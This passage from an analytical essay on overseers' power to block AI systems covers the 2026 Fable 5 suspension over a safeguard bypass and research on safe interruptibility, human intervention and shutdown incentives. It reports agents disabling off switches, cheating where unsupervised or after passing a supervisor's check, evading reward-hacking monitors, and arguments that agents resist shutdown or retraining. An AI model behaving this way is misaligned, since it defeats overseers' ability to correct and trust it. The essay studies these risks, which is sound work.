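Let c be the effort it takes her to act, measured on the same line. Under a stop-order rule, she allows any release within |q| + c of 0, because blocking it is not worth the effort. Under a licence requirement, approving takes effort, so she approves only releases within |q| − c of 0. If |q| is 0.4 and c is 0.2, the developer can release at 0.6 under the stop-order rule, but only at 0.2 under the licence requirement. If c is greater than |q|, she never approves a release under the licence requirement, even one that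 matches her ideal exactly.

A licence requirement also gives the developer a reason to supply evidence, whereas under a stop-order rule the overseer has to find it. The default outcome tends to be better for the overseer too, because refusing an unreleased product takes nothing away from existing users. But some evidence appears only after outsiders have used the system, so an overseer who licenses releases may still need to issue stop orders later.

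### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of cyber-defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the Fable release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

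On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Anthropic left the model up, and at 5:21 that afternoon it received a letter from the Commerce Department.

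The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any foreign person. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He thinks the legal authority was plausible but contestable, because it is far from clear that remote use of a model counts as an export.

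The order allowed American users to keep their access, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. A full shutdown seems to have been the intention. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on a call that the order meant the company could not have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

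Until 12 June, Anthropic could keep the models running unless the government acted. The letter reversed that default, so the models stayed off until the government acted, and officials could take as long as they liked.

If both sides had known everything, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, Anthropic would have offered a release that the government would accept, or at least taken the model down when officials asked. It may have done neither because it misjudged how officials would react. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. But the government had raised no objection before the release, so Anthropic had little evidence of how officials would react until Amazon's report arrived.

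### The dispute over the evidence

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

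David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that neither the government nor the partner that found the bypass shared Anthropic's view that it was not serious. He found that view hard to reconcile with the company's own warnings that Mythos was a cyberweapon.

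Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to the account thezvi reproduces, the researchers asked several models to review code with known or deliberately planted flaws for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked for the code to be fixed, and through several manual steps turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work that should never have triggered an export control.

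Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in the report and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

Even if a demonstration is harmless, the same route around the safeguards might lead to something worse. thezvi suggests an experiment that would help test this, using real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found an exploit that weaker models could not. Researchers would check whether people using Fable 5 with the disputed technique did any better than people using the weaker models. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't rule out a worse result elsewhere. Still, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company has an interest in the results of its own tests,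 but Moussouris reached a similar view, and the government had published no technical case against them when it issued the order.

If Anthropic is right, blocking Fable 5 took little away from attackers, because they could get the same help elsewhere. On the line, that would mean rivals had kept q far from where the government wanted it.

Using the block may also have worsened the default outcome for next time. The security expert Alex Stamos, quoted by thezvi, said that US businesses were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and turning to open-weight models. Once customers switch, it is harder for the US government to protect them by blocking an American company.

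### The staged return

Officials were vague at first about what would end the suspension. Sacks said the government wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the bypass. But Willison (2026) quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the decision might ultimately depend on an "attitude fix", after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. In the letter, he reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

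Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong too, it is hard to say how much safety the new classifier added.

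The threat of a block gives a developer a reason to satisfy the overseer, but doing so makes the system safer only if the overseer is worried about the right risks.

### Who chose the remedy

Sacks demanded a result, that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company could have obeyed the June directive by leaving both models off indefinitely. Up to that point, the government was using only a power to stop. But Anthropic says it trained the classifier while "working closely with the government", so it is unclear how much officials specified.

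The terms of the return went further. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to three things:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity.

He added that he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. The company presented some of these promises as a continuation of earlier cooperation, so the suspension may not have prompted all of them.

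Anthropic has to act to keep these promises, and it cannot keep them by leaving a model switched off. Some of the required actions concern models it has yet to build. The government had no legal power to demand a say in future releases, but it obtained one by offering to lift a block.

Romer and Rosenthal's model helps explain how a veto could achieve so much, once the roles are reversed. In their model the developer makes the final offer, but after 12 June the government was closer to setting the terms. Suppose the default outcome is at −0.8 and the overseer makes the final offer. The developer accepts anything no further from its ideal of 1 than the default, which is 1.8 away. The overseer can therefore propose her own ideal, 0, and get it. If the developer made the final offer with the same default and the same veto, the release would be at 0.8.

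The government was somewhat constrained, because a long ban on a leading American model could shake confidence in the whole US industry. For that reason, Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement. But Anthropic was losing business every day and had no obvious way to force a decision. thezvi guesses that the company might have won in court, but only by giving up most of its chance of a political settlement.

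An overseer who can block indefinitely, name terms and wait more easily than the developer has much of the power to originate proposals. This weakens the argument that governments should have only a veto because a veto is hard to abuse. Officials who cannot order a company to do something may be able to demand it as a condition of lifting a block. Clear resumption conditions limit this, because a developer that has met them can demand its product back. Anthropic had no such conditions to cite in June.

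### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI changed its plans for its next model, GPT-5.6, without being ordered to. In late June, two White House offices asked it to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

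OpenAI agreed to the request and opened a preview on 26 June to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber-defenders, among others. The company said it complied because it believed this was the strongest path to broader availability within weeks. A proposer facing a veto would reason similarly, conceding something now to get a better answer soon.

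After further government tests and meetings, OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, ending a 13-day limited preview. Fable 5 had been offline for almost three weeks, which interrupted its users' work, but OpenAI's existing customers could keep using the models they had during the delay. Asking before the launch therefore gave the government a much better default outcome than it had with Fable 5.

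The threat of a block probably made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse, though OpenAI might have agreed without it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. After the Fable 5 order, one person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House again. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order, and it gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools.

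OpenAI's legal position was quite different from Anthropic's. Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary agreements dating back to a memorandum OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. An executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

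So the law allowed OpenAI to go ahead if the government said nothing, but OpenAI waited anyway. The arrangement worked much like a licence, but without the clear criteria and right of appeal that usually make a licence tolerable. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found it unclear what criteria a customer had to meet to join the preview, even though officials approved customers case by case. And because the government maintained that it had decided nothing, OpenAI would have had no formal refusal to appeal.

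## How a learning system changes when it is blocked

A company softens a proposal because its managers expect a refusal. A system in training can change in a similar way without expecting anything. If blocks affect how training adjusts its weights, the system gradually does less of whatever leads to a block. It might do less of the harm the overseer had in mind, but it might also show less of the behaviour that lets her see the harm. The fourth of the five conditions, robustness to adaptation, depends on which of these happens, and that depends a good deal on how training uses the block.

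### Lost reward, changed data and replaced actions

If an overseer stops a robot halfway through a delivery, the robot misses the reward for delivering, so the training algorithm lowers the value it assigns to whatever led up to the stop. Designers can also penalize interventions directly. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots under human supervision, describes a method called RLIF that treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward.

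A block also changes the data a system learns from. Chen's grid learner, for example, could never try stepping right along the top row. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a related effect in language models. The researchers made switching to another action after a failure rare in the training data. Later reinforcement learning made switching rarer still, because reinforcement learning can reward only the actions a model takes. The experiment involved no block, but a block that keeps an action out of the data should have much the same effect.

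Finally, the overseer may replace the system's action with another, like a driving instructor who grabs the wheel. The algorithm can then credit the result either to the action the system proposed or to the one that took place. HIL-SERL, a method for training real robots, also stores the person's corrections as examples for the robot to learn from.

A single stop can have all of these effects at once. Whoever writes the training code decides how much the stop changes the model's weights, and that person may not be the overseer.

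### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how people could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. If these shutdowns count as part of the task, an outdoor trip is worth only 0.5 on average (ignoring the time spent going out), so the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator's attempt to keep the robot dry has accidentally changed its task.

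Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a change to the agent's behaviour rather than to its surroundings. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. When the operator interrupts, a second policy, such as "stop moving" or "go back inside", temporarily replaces the agent's own. The robot then appears in the record to have gone inside of its own accord.

Three things specify an interruption scheme: a function I that gives the situations in which to interrupt, the substitute policy, and a number θ between 0 and 1 that limits how often an interruption takes effect. The agent's actual behaviour is the mixture

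θI × (substitute policy) + (1 − θI) × (own policy).

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent's own policy safely interruptible if it becomes as good as the best possible policy for the original task, even though the agent learned it while people kept interrupting. More exactly, the gap between the reward this policy would collect from the situations the interrupted agent ends up in and the most that any policy could collect from there, if nobody ever interrupted again, must shrink to zero over time. For any I and any substitute policy, there must be a way to raise θ towards 1 that meets this condition.

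Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on a single term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each step, both nudge the estimate towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to situation s′, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

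Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent took next.

The number γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside and the operator interrupts it. Q-learning values the step by the best action the robot could have taken next, which is to carry a box, so going back inside instead doesn't change the target. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took next, so its estimate settles at a blend of interrupted and uninterrupted trips. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not.

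In their counterexample for Sarsa, the agent can stay in one place, where it earns 0.9 at every step and nobody interrupts it. It can also earn 1 by moving to a second place, where it keeps earning 1 at every step unless an operator forces it to take an action worth nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay put, and the operator never gets to interrupt it again.

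The repair, called Safe Sarsa, changes the update so that whenever the operator has forced an action, the agent learns from an action drawn from its own policy instead. The estimates then converge to the values they would have had without interruptions.

### What the proof assumes

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations and an agent that tries every action in each of them infinitely often. It also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. This is a serious restriction, because those are the mistakes people most want a stop button to prevent. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so interruptions may still distort what the agent does in the meantime.

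Another drawback involves θ, the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button. If the button always worked, there would be things the agent never tried, as happened with Chen's learner under a permanent ban, so the proof needs some presses to fail, especially early on. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong give, the button can fail one time in ten after 100 visits to a situation and one time in a hundred after 10,000. That is acceptable in a warehouse if the worst outcome is a wet robot. For a system that could do serious damage, people would want a button that always works at the start, when they know the system least.

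Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward. That assumption fits when an overseer interrupts a robot because of rain, which is not the robot's fault. It fits much less well when she interrupts because the system is doing something harmful that its reward happens to favour. Safe interruptibility keeps the agent from learning to resist interruption but doesn't change its aims, so the agent still learns the harmful behaviour just as well as it would have without her, and does it whenever she is not there to interrupt.

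They prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They offer this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down, and it does show that great learning ability alone need not lead to resistance. But in *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky treats interruptibility as one part of the larger problem of building agents that let people correct them. That problem also includes agents that reason about their own shutdown.

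Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm can be repaired as easily as Sarsa. They named policy search, which adjusts the policy directly without a table of values, as a doubtful case. This matters because developers mostly train language models with policy gradients, a form of policy search. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists both Sarsa and policy gradients as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

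### Algorithms that ignore a block and algorithms that adapt

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the question from interruptions to anything that makes the action taken differ from the one the policy chose, including safety constraints, faulty motors and damage the agent does to itself. It describes two ways an agent can adapt. The agent can steer towards situations where the modification restricts it less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can change its policy so that the modification is not triggered.

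They compared four algorithms. Virtual Sarsa is essentially Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is the unmodified version, which learns from the actions that took place. The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and keeps variations that earn more total reward, without using individual steps.

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task for real and doing it in a simulation. Honest work earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation. The reward is flawed, so cheating earns one point more than honest work in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. They trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm gave the same result every time. They also ran two of the older gridworlds, one with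 an off switch that the agent can disable and one with whisky that gives the agent a small reward and then makes its movements erratic.

| Algorithm | Supervised task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, cheats openly, is always caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, cheats openly, is always caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and cheats | Yes | No |
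| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, passes the check and cheats afterwards | Yes | No |

The evolution strategy scored highest on its own reward, and the two algorithms that ignored the supervisor scored lowest. Langlois and Everitt argue that those two are still preferable, because an agent that keeps cheating openly shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

How an algorithm responds to being blocked depends on the quantity it is built to get right. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm was on-policy, learning about the policy it is following, or off-policy like Q-learning, which can learn about another. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

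The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring a modification, since an algorithm that ignores the supervisor also ignores its own drunkenness. To get both cases right, the designer has to decide which events the algorithm should ignore as interference and which it should learn from as part of the world.

Developers of language-model agents can easily make that choice wrongly. When a safeguard refuses an agent's command, the agent typically gets an error message and carries on. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the refusal is an ordinary event in the agent's environment. If developers train on such episodes and score them by whether the task got done, even Q-learning would learn to take the safeguard into account.

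### A person at the controls of Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried the most thorough form of blocking, in which a person watches every step. Their agents were very small by today's standards, but the experiment is historically useful because they counted both the disasters and the hours people spent.

The agents learned three Atari games, and the researchers defined one event in each as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was dying on the first level. For about four and a half hours (four in Pong), one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game, replaced every catastrophic move with a safe one, and penalized the agent for attempting it. The researchers then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate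 that person's decisions. The Blocker took over and checked every move for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Road Runner was harder partly because the catastrophe, dying, could earn the agent more points. If it died at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level, where points came more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent stumbled on a way of dying that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised level. The agent had no model of the Blocker. It tried actions more or less at random, and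 training reinforced those that scored. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labelled and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

They also tested whether a penalty could prevent catastrophes without the block. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain from the forbidden move. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes but never stopped altogether. In Pong, the reason seems to have been forgetting. Once an agent avoids a mistake, examples of it disappear from the training data, and further training overwrites what the agent learned. Even after the supervised agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the forbidden move swung between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, its attempts at the move fell from 0.012 per game to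 0.003. In a version that always took its top-rated move, attempts fell from 0.079 per game to zero.

The human hours were the main obstacle to going further, and a more careful system requires more of them, because someone has to watch it longer to learn what its rare failures look like. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 frames, and had to label 120 of them, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts became as rare as one in 100,000 frames. Had it been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, which takes far longer to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

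All the catastrophes were also ones that a person could avert at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. If the fatal error comes hundreds of frames earlier, the person has to understand the game, and the method becomes much harder to apply.

### Human intervention since then

Most recent work on people stepping in during training concerns robot arms, and usually aims to make learning faster. It has undermined the assumption, safe in the Atari experiment, that the person is right. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that people steering a robot to hang up a decorative knot moved consistently while picking the knot up, but inconsistently wherever the task needed precision. The paper's method therefore keeps the robot close to the human example where people are consistent, and lets it learn its own movements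 where they aren't. The method reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

*Q-OIL* (2026) measured how noisy human corrections are. Eight people who knew how to operate robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as data of mixed quality. These results fit the idea that rejecting takes less knowledge than designing, because a person may be right to step in and still choose a poor move. They don't establish it, though, because the *Q-OIL* figure only compares the person's action with the robot's and doesn't show how often stepping in was justified.

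The labour problem has eased somewhat but hasn't gone away. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) still describes a "human bottleneck" in which fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely people can supervise. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to notice when a robot isn't making progress and bring it back on course. The model cut human interventions by 57 per cent compared with the best earlier methods and raised the success rate by 8.6 per cent. It is in a sense the Blocker's successor, though it guards mainly against wasted time. A learned supervisor can have gaps in its training data, just as the Blocker did, which is a good reason to keep a human able to take over, as *UniIntervene++* does.

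### When blocks fall and harm rises

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how selection works. A system makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are harmful. The overseer recognises and blocks 18, and the other 2 pass. Training then penalises whatever she blocked. Suppose that half of the 18 become harmless, the other half become harmful in ways she cannot see, and nothing else changes.

She now blocks nothing. The system makes 11 harmful proposals instead of 20, but all 11 pass, so the number of harmful proposals that pass has risen from 2 to 11.

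Before the training, the 18 visible proposals did no damage because she stopped them. Making one of them harmless therefore prevents no harm while she is on duty, but hiding its danger from her adds some. If the training hides the danger in a share h of the 18, the harm rises from 2 to 2 + 18h.

The example leaves out two possibilities that could make the penalty worthwhile. First, training might generalise, so that the system also gives up the 2 harmful proposals the overseer never saw. The penalty would then reduce harm as long as fewer than one in nine of the blocked proposals became invisible to the overseer. Second, the system might sometimes run unsupervised after training, in which case the harm would be 20 without the penalty and 11 with it.

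The result of blocking a behaviour depends on how much of it continues undetected, and experiments suggest that this varies with the monitor's design. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that monitors giving a small language model more learning signal suppressed cheating but were evaded more often. Better designs cut cheating from 70–100 per cent to zero in two test environments. A penalty can therefore work, but people can confirm that it has only by measuring the cheating independently of the monitor.

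Fewer blocks are evidence of a safer system only if the overseer also knows that her ability to spot harm has held up. In the example, her record shows blocks falling from 18 to none. It would look the same if all 18 had become harmless, leaving 2 harmful proposals, or if all 18 had become invisible to her, leaving 20. If she looks only at that record, she might well conclude that the system is now safe. She could have experts examine a random sample of the proposals that passed, more closely than she can examine everything. But even if the experts never make a mistake, a sample of 100 would miss all 11 harmful proposals about three times in ten. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another kind of check, which measures, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

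The example also blurs the line between the power to stop and the power to originate. The overseer only refused, but her refusals retrained the system, and retraining belongs to the power to originate. It is an odd use of that power because nobody chose the result. A penalty makes the system less likely to repeat what she blocked, but doesn't specify what it should do instead.

### Keeping blocks out, freezing learning and redesigning

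One remedy is to keep blocks out of the training signal, as Safe Sarsa does. The system then keeps making its 18 visible proposals and the overseer keeps blocking them, which is tedious but holds the harm at 2 and keeps the problem visible. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, posted on the Alignment Forum in 2025, similarly recommends improving a model's behaviour in ways that do not reduce people's ability to notice when it misbehaves.

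Deleting the blocked episodes from the data will not achieve this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce another bias. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an example from Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. Cursor discarded one kind of failed attempt from training, and the model began to fail in that way on tasks it would probably have got wrong, since discarded attempts were never penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting those failures as bad results. At another point the reward penalised bad edits to code but not a failure to edit, and the model edited less and less until Cursor changed the reward.

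Blocks can also shape a system through people's choices. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest blocks, it has selected for low block counts even though no algorithm used data about blocks.

A second remedy is to freeze learning while the system operates, so that no block can change the weights. In Pong, freezing also preserved the restraint the agent had already learned. Learning has to be off for the whole period, not just when somebody presses the button, because ending a trial early still reduces the total reward the agent collects in it, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out. Even then, an agent can respond to a block within the same task by reading the error message and trying something else. And if the developer later trains a new model on the logs, the blocks become part of its training data.

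Freezing a model also means giving up improvements, and companies are under commercial pressure not to do it. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its model as often as every five hours. In its own comparison, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies to the updated model. An overseer of such a system has only a few hours to notice how her last round of blocks has changed it.

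Both of these remedies leave the system's bad proposals as they were. To remove the cause, someone must stop the system, find out why it makes them, and change the reward, the training tasks or the tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. The company used the failures to write new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in use. That is the right thing to check, though the claim is the company's own.

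Redesign, like a penalty, can select for systems that hide a fault. Engineers who keep adjusting a system until the alarms stop may have removed the fault or only hidden it, so they need some tests that they didn't use while making the adjustments. Redesign also requires the power to originate changes. Keeping blocks out of the training signal and freezing the weights require less of this power, but somebody still has to build the training process that way. An overseer who can only refuse has to leave that work to the developer. If the developer sends back a system that gives her nothing to block, she still has to find out whether the fault was removed or hidden.

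## Whether a capable agent has reason to accept being stopped

The learners in the last section changed because training adjusted them after each block. An agent that can plan may change its behaviour before it is blocked, by working out that somebody might stop it and what it would lose. This matters a great deal if the agent can influence the switch, the overseer's information or the number of copies running, but less if the overseer fully controls the machines, since she can then cut the power without the agent's agreement. The fourth condition, robustness to adaptation, would be much easier to meet if a capable agent had no reason to interfere.

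(To say that an agent wants or prefers something means here only that it reliably chooses whatever leads there. It implies nothing about feelings.)

### Why almost any goal seems to favour staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes his remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The machine will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so if it is sufficiently intelligent, it has a reason to disable its off switch.

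In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, although nobody had programmed it to survive. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes his description of self-protection and similar drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into a thesis now known as instrumental convergence. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a very wide range of final goals. His list includes survival, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged, so an agent would have a reason to resist retraining as well as shutdown.

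Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open, and being shut down removes an agent's options. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what happens under most rearrangements of its values.

In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar tried to model trained agents more closely. They assumed that training fixes an agent's rewards only in situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with its training is equally likely. Some of these functions make shutting down the best choice in a new situation. But if the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to, a sufficiently patient agent does better by staying on. The swapped function is just as likely as the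 original. With enough such states to swap, the fraction of agents that favour shutdown becomes arbitrarily small.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the equal-likelihood assumption implausible. The same assumption would imply that an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to leave it alone. Trained systems learn general features such as theft and apply them to new cases, imperfectly but far better than chance.

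The philosopher Gallow objects to Bostrom's thesis more directly. He asks which choices an agent's desires will tend to favour if its basic desires are picked at random. Clark reports that Gallow finds a bias towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, but no such bias towards survival. Gallow would give no better than even odds that the agent promotes its own survival.

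Clark replies that his own argument doesn't depend on a random draw. Shutdown lowers the chance of achieving any goal that takes time and requires the agent itself to keep working on it. This seems right, and it covers many of the long tasks that people now hand to agents. But an agent may have several goals, and as Thorstad points out, survival can help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. So the argument shows that many agents have *a* reason to avoid being stopped, but not how much that reason weighs against their other reasons.

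### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes if a robot's only aim is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. The robot has a plan and three options: it can carry out the plan at once, bypassing her; switch itself off; or tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

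Say the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she can tell which. The options are then worth

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switching itself off: 0

waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human cancels the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot benefits from the switch because it learns something about the plan from her decision. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing and would have no reason to keep the switch working.

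Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls to 2 when *e* reaches 0.4, and beyond that the robot does better by bypassing her. More generally, if the robot gives the plan a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, waiting beats acting only if

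*e* < 1 − *p*.

The robot has reason to wait for a person's decision only if she is wrong less often than it expects its own plan to be. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of its plan will wait for anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but one that is 99 per cent sure will wait only for somebody who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. So a more capable robot may have less reason to wait, even if it fully shares the person's goals. Sometimes people would want it not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

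The threshold depends on the kind of mistakes people make. In the original paper, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that that analysis unrealistically models an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option. In their version, the human reasons well, but within limits, and the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants.

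They also describe how ordinary training could make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often show people two answers and have them pick the better one. Someone who finds the two incomparable still has to choose, and may choose differently next time. A system that learns from these choices will treat the reversal as a mistake, which in the example above would raise its estimate of *e*.

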